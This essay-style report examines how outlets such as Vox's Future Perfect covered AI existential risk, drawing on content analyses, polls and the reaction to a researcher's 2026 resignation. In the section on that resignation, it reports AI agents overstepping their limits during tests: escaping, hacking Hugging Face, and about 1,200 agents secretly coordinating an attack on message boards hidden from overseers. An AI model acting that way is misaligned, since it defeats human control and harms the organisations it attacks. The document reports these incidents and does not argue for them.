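Some outlets covered AI risk before Future Perfect opened in 2018. In 2017, Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz published an analysis of 30 years of AI coverage in the New York Times. They found growing concern about losing control of AI, along with hope for benefits such as better healthcare, according to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026). The 2016 exchange between Oren Etzioni and Stuart Russell that Piper described in her explainer appeared in MIT Technology Review.

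The outlets also disagree about which dangers matter most. Piper's explainer led with extinction and treated biased software as a smaller case of the same problem. In June 2023, two weeks after leading researchers signed a statement on extinction, MIT Technology Review ran an article headlined "It's time to talk about the real AI risks", which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites. The Intercept has been blunter. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". Time gave space to the opposite view. In 2023 it published an op-ed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was willing to see data centres bombed to enforce a global ban on AI development, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Will AI wipe out humanity?*

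The New York Times covered AI risk mostly through news reporting. It interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, when he left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and in 2024 it reported on the OpenAI employees who wanted a right to warn the public. Future Perfect started with explainers and moved into investigative reporting with its coverage of OpenAI's exit agreements.

A few articles can't show what any of these outlets usually publishes. Content analyses, in which researchers code large samples of articles, are better evidence, but those that name their outlets leave out Vox. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) covers 5,846 articles published from six months before ChatGPT's launch to six months after it. They came from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News and the Guardian.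 Coverage of AI rose tenfold after the launch, and writers linked AI with danger more often. The sample excludes the New York Times and the Washington Post because of their paywalls.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a larger sample of 42,853 articles from 168 outlets in 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers had an AI model list the negative effects of AI that each article described, then sorted the 47,731 entries into six categories. Societal risks were the most common, while existential risks came fifth, ahead only of environmental ones. This counts against the idea that extinction dominated the news, although the tally counts a magazine cover the same as a passing remark. The researchers compared regions and political leanings rather than individual outlets, so the results cannot show how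 Vox differs, even if it is in the sample.

Older studies of AI coverage relied on newspapers. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) describes two of these studies. One covered five American newspapers from 2009 to 2018, in which business and technology were the main subjects. The other covered the New York Times, the Washington Post, the Guardian and USA Today from 1977 to 2019. Neither included Vox. Future Perfect probably gives existential risk a larger share of its AI coverage than these newspapers do, given how it chooses subjects, but nobody seems to have measured the difference.

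Ryazanov and colleagues describe a study of 30 years of American and British coverage, which found that the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the space given to such experts and that reporters favoured people in industry over academics. Piper's explainer was unusual in giving academics prominence.

### What set off the 2023 surge

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. In February 2023 the New York Times ran a front-page story about a reporter's disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. More than 30,000 people signed its letter, according to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023). Hinton left Google in May. Later that month the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing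 the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. In June, Time's cover read "The End of Humanity", with the letters A and I highlighted.

The share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. But Pew's question is about AI in general, so worries about jobs or cheating at school could explain much of the rise. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the letter and the statement.

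None of these events depended on Vox. The statement's influence is easier to trace than that of any article. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note that Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, repeated its warning in a speech to the European Parliament that September. When Fast Company Middle East accused effective altruists of engineering the panic, it named the philosopher William MacAskill, Yudkowsky and Sam Bankman-Fried, but not Vox or Future Perfect.

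*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey*, an academic review that appeared in March 2023, lists Piper's explainer among its references, a small sign of the explainer's influence at the time. Many newly worried people may also have found the explainer through a search engine, but there are no public figures to confirm this.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026

In the second week of September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence. The post drew more than 100 million views within days, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). An earlier warning, Jan Leike's 2024 post about leaving OpenAI, drew 6.1 million. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic,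 backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%.

Politicians in both parties responded within about 48 hours. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, was working on a bill to pause AI development.

Coxon's argument was not new, so Lichtenberg looks to Coxon's audience to explain the attention it received. In February and March 2026, public opinion had turned against data centres, the huge buildings that house AI's computers. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter. Lichtenberg also suggests an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is not evidence for or against the risk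 of extinction.

The backlash against data centres explains why people were ready to distrust AI companies, but that summer's accidents seem to explain their fear of extinction better than electricity bills do. In late July, OpenAI reported that some of its AI agents had escaped during a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), outside investigators found a month later that about 1,200 agents had planned the attack together on message boards they had secretly built. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed break-ins by their own agents. When Coxon said that companies were losing control, readers could think of recent examples, unlike Piper's readers in 2018.

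Safety campaigners had also been paying for publicity. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes their shift from persuading elite institutions to reaching the public through online video. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects, and one YouTube video paid for by the campaign group ControlAI got 1.6 million views. Future Perfect, whose readers are older and highly educated, fits the earlier strategy better than the new one.

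Future Perfect played no obvious part in this sequence. Coxon posted directly to X, and by then Piper and Matthews had left Vox. The closest link is OpenAI's retreat from its exit agreements in 2024, which may have made it easier for Coxon to accuse OpenAI by name. This is only a possibility, since it is not clear when he left or what he signed.

### Why the polls seem to disagree

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of Americans said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). Yet the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to relationships.

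Both results can be right. Someone might rate their worry about losing their job at nine out of ten and their worry about extinction at seven. Quinnipiac would count that person as concerned about human survival, because it asked about that danger by itself. In a survey that asked for a ranking, the same person would put extinction below jobs. Quinnipiac also asked whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival, and people can be somewhat concerned about something they think very unlikely.

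In Seismic's message test in October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time from a set of 18 and asked them to pick the most and least compelling. Each person did this 15 times. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. The test was meant to find out what would move people to sign a petition or contact a politician, which is different from what frightens them. It also took place nearly a year before Coxon resigned, so the ranking may have changed.

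Poll results also depend on which answers are offered. Pew lets people say they are equally concerned and excited, and 37% did so in June 2026, leaving 52% more concerned and 9% more excited. Quinnipiac's March poll asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55% chose harm while 34% chose good. Much of the difference between Pew's 9% and Quinnipiac's 34% probably comes from people who would have taken Pew's middle option. Offering "not sure" has a similar effect, and the survey researcher Eileen Yam told 80,000 Hours that up to about a fifth of people choose it on some questions about AI.

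In all five surveys that Roser compares, more Americans are negative than positive about AI. But the interviews for four of the five ended before Coxon's post, so the September surge can't have caused most of this negativity. The fifth survey, by Ipsos, took place in October.

The clearest evidence from just after the surge is a poll of 2,140 adults conducted on 24–28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% chose "too fast", including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. People could give both the top rating, so this doesn't contradict Seismic's ranking.

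Comparing different polls is also an unreliable way to measure change. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement. Quinnipiac's figure three years later was close, at 73%, but it measured concern rather than agreement that the risk deserves priority.

### Whether the coverage was biased

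Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote a book on media coverage of technology companies, argues in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that reporters quote warnings about AI without explaining who is behind them. Many of those giving the warnings belong to effective altruism or to rationalism, an overlapping movement that formed around Yudkowsky's writing. Weiss-Blatt says reporters rarely mention the movements' largest funders, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and, until FTX collapsed, Bankman-Fried. She wants reporters to explain in every such story who is giving the warning, what ideas shaped it and who funds that person's work.

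The charge of hiding these ties fits Future Perfect less well than most outlets, because Vox announced the connection with effective altruism when it launched the section. Weiss-Blatt even quotes Piper, on the Vox podcast Good Robot, to explain how much the two movements overlap. But someone who finds a single article through a search may not know about these ties, or that one of the section's donors had invested in Anthropic, so openness about the section as a whole doesn't fully replace a note in the article.

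Defenders can also point to Future Perfect's critical reporting as evidence of its independence. Its work on OpenAI is weaker evidence than it looks, because many effective altruists already distrusted the company and wanted its former staff to speak. Its coverage of Bankman-Fried is a better test because he had been the movement's largest funder. In November 2022, days after his company collapsed, Piper published messages in which he admitted that much of his public talk about ethics had been for show. The article disclosed that his family's foundation had awarded Future Perfect a grant for a project that was now on hold. Fast Company Middle East later cited his admission in criticizing effective altruism. But other newsrooms were also investigating him by then, and tough reporting while he was still rich and admired would have been stronger evidence.

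The complaint that speculative dangers get too much room is harder to settle. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball complains that journalists barely questioned Coxon's claims and assumed that people who build AI must know best. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. Bristow and colleagues trace much of the quarrel to a disagreement over how likely people are to build AI agents they can't control. Someone who thinks the chance is negligible will find almost any coverage excessive, while a section that picks subjects by importance has to cover even a fairly small chance of extinction. The summer's escapes make loss of control less speculative than it was in 2018, but they don't show that it would end in extinction.

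### Whether extinction talk distracts from present harms

Critics' second objection is that if readers can worry about only so much, stories about extinction might leave them less concerned about biased software, misinformation and lost jobs. This objection would matter even if the danger of extinction were real. In 2023 an editorial in the journal Nature, which *Big bang, low bar* recounts in a reply, urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday while AI posed risks today.

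Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant read five headlines with their opening lines, about either existential risks, immediate harms or AI's benefits, except for a control group that read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in writing quality. Participants then rated AI's capabilities. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

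The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and by 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third could be chance. People thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they read.

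One result did suggest distraction. In the second study, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was just short of significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests (p = 0.051). In the third study, with 4,800 new participants, those who read about existential risk rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance.

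This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, but it comes from five headlines and answers given straight afterwards, so it can't rule out a slow effect from years of coverage. Readers can also worry about two issues at once more easily than legislatures can draft bills on both, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

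Evidence about institutions is thinner. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk and argue that the papers' speculative claims get in the way of regulating present harms. But they examined the papers' assumptions and did not measure whether any regulator had neglected those harms. Bristow and colleagues point out that the two camps support many of the same policies and both distrust technology companies, so attention to one danger can sometimes help with the other. For example, a law protecting whistleblowers would cover employees who report a biased hiring system or an escaped AI agent.
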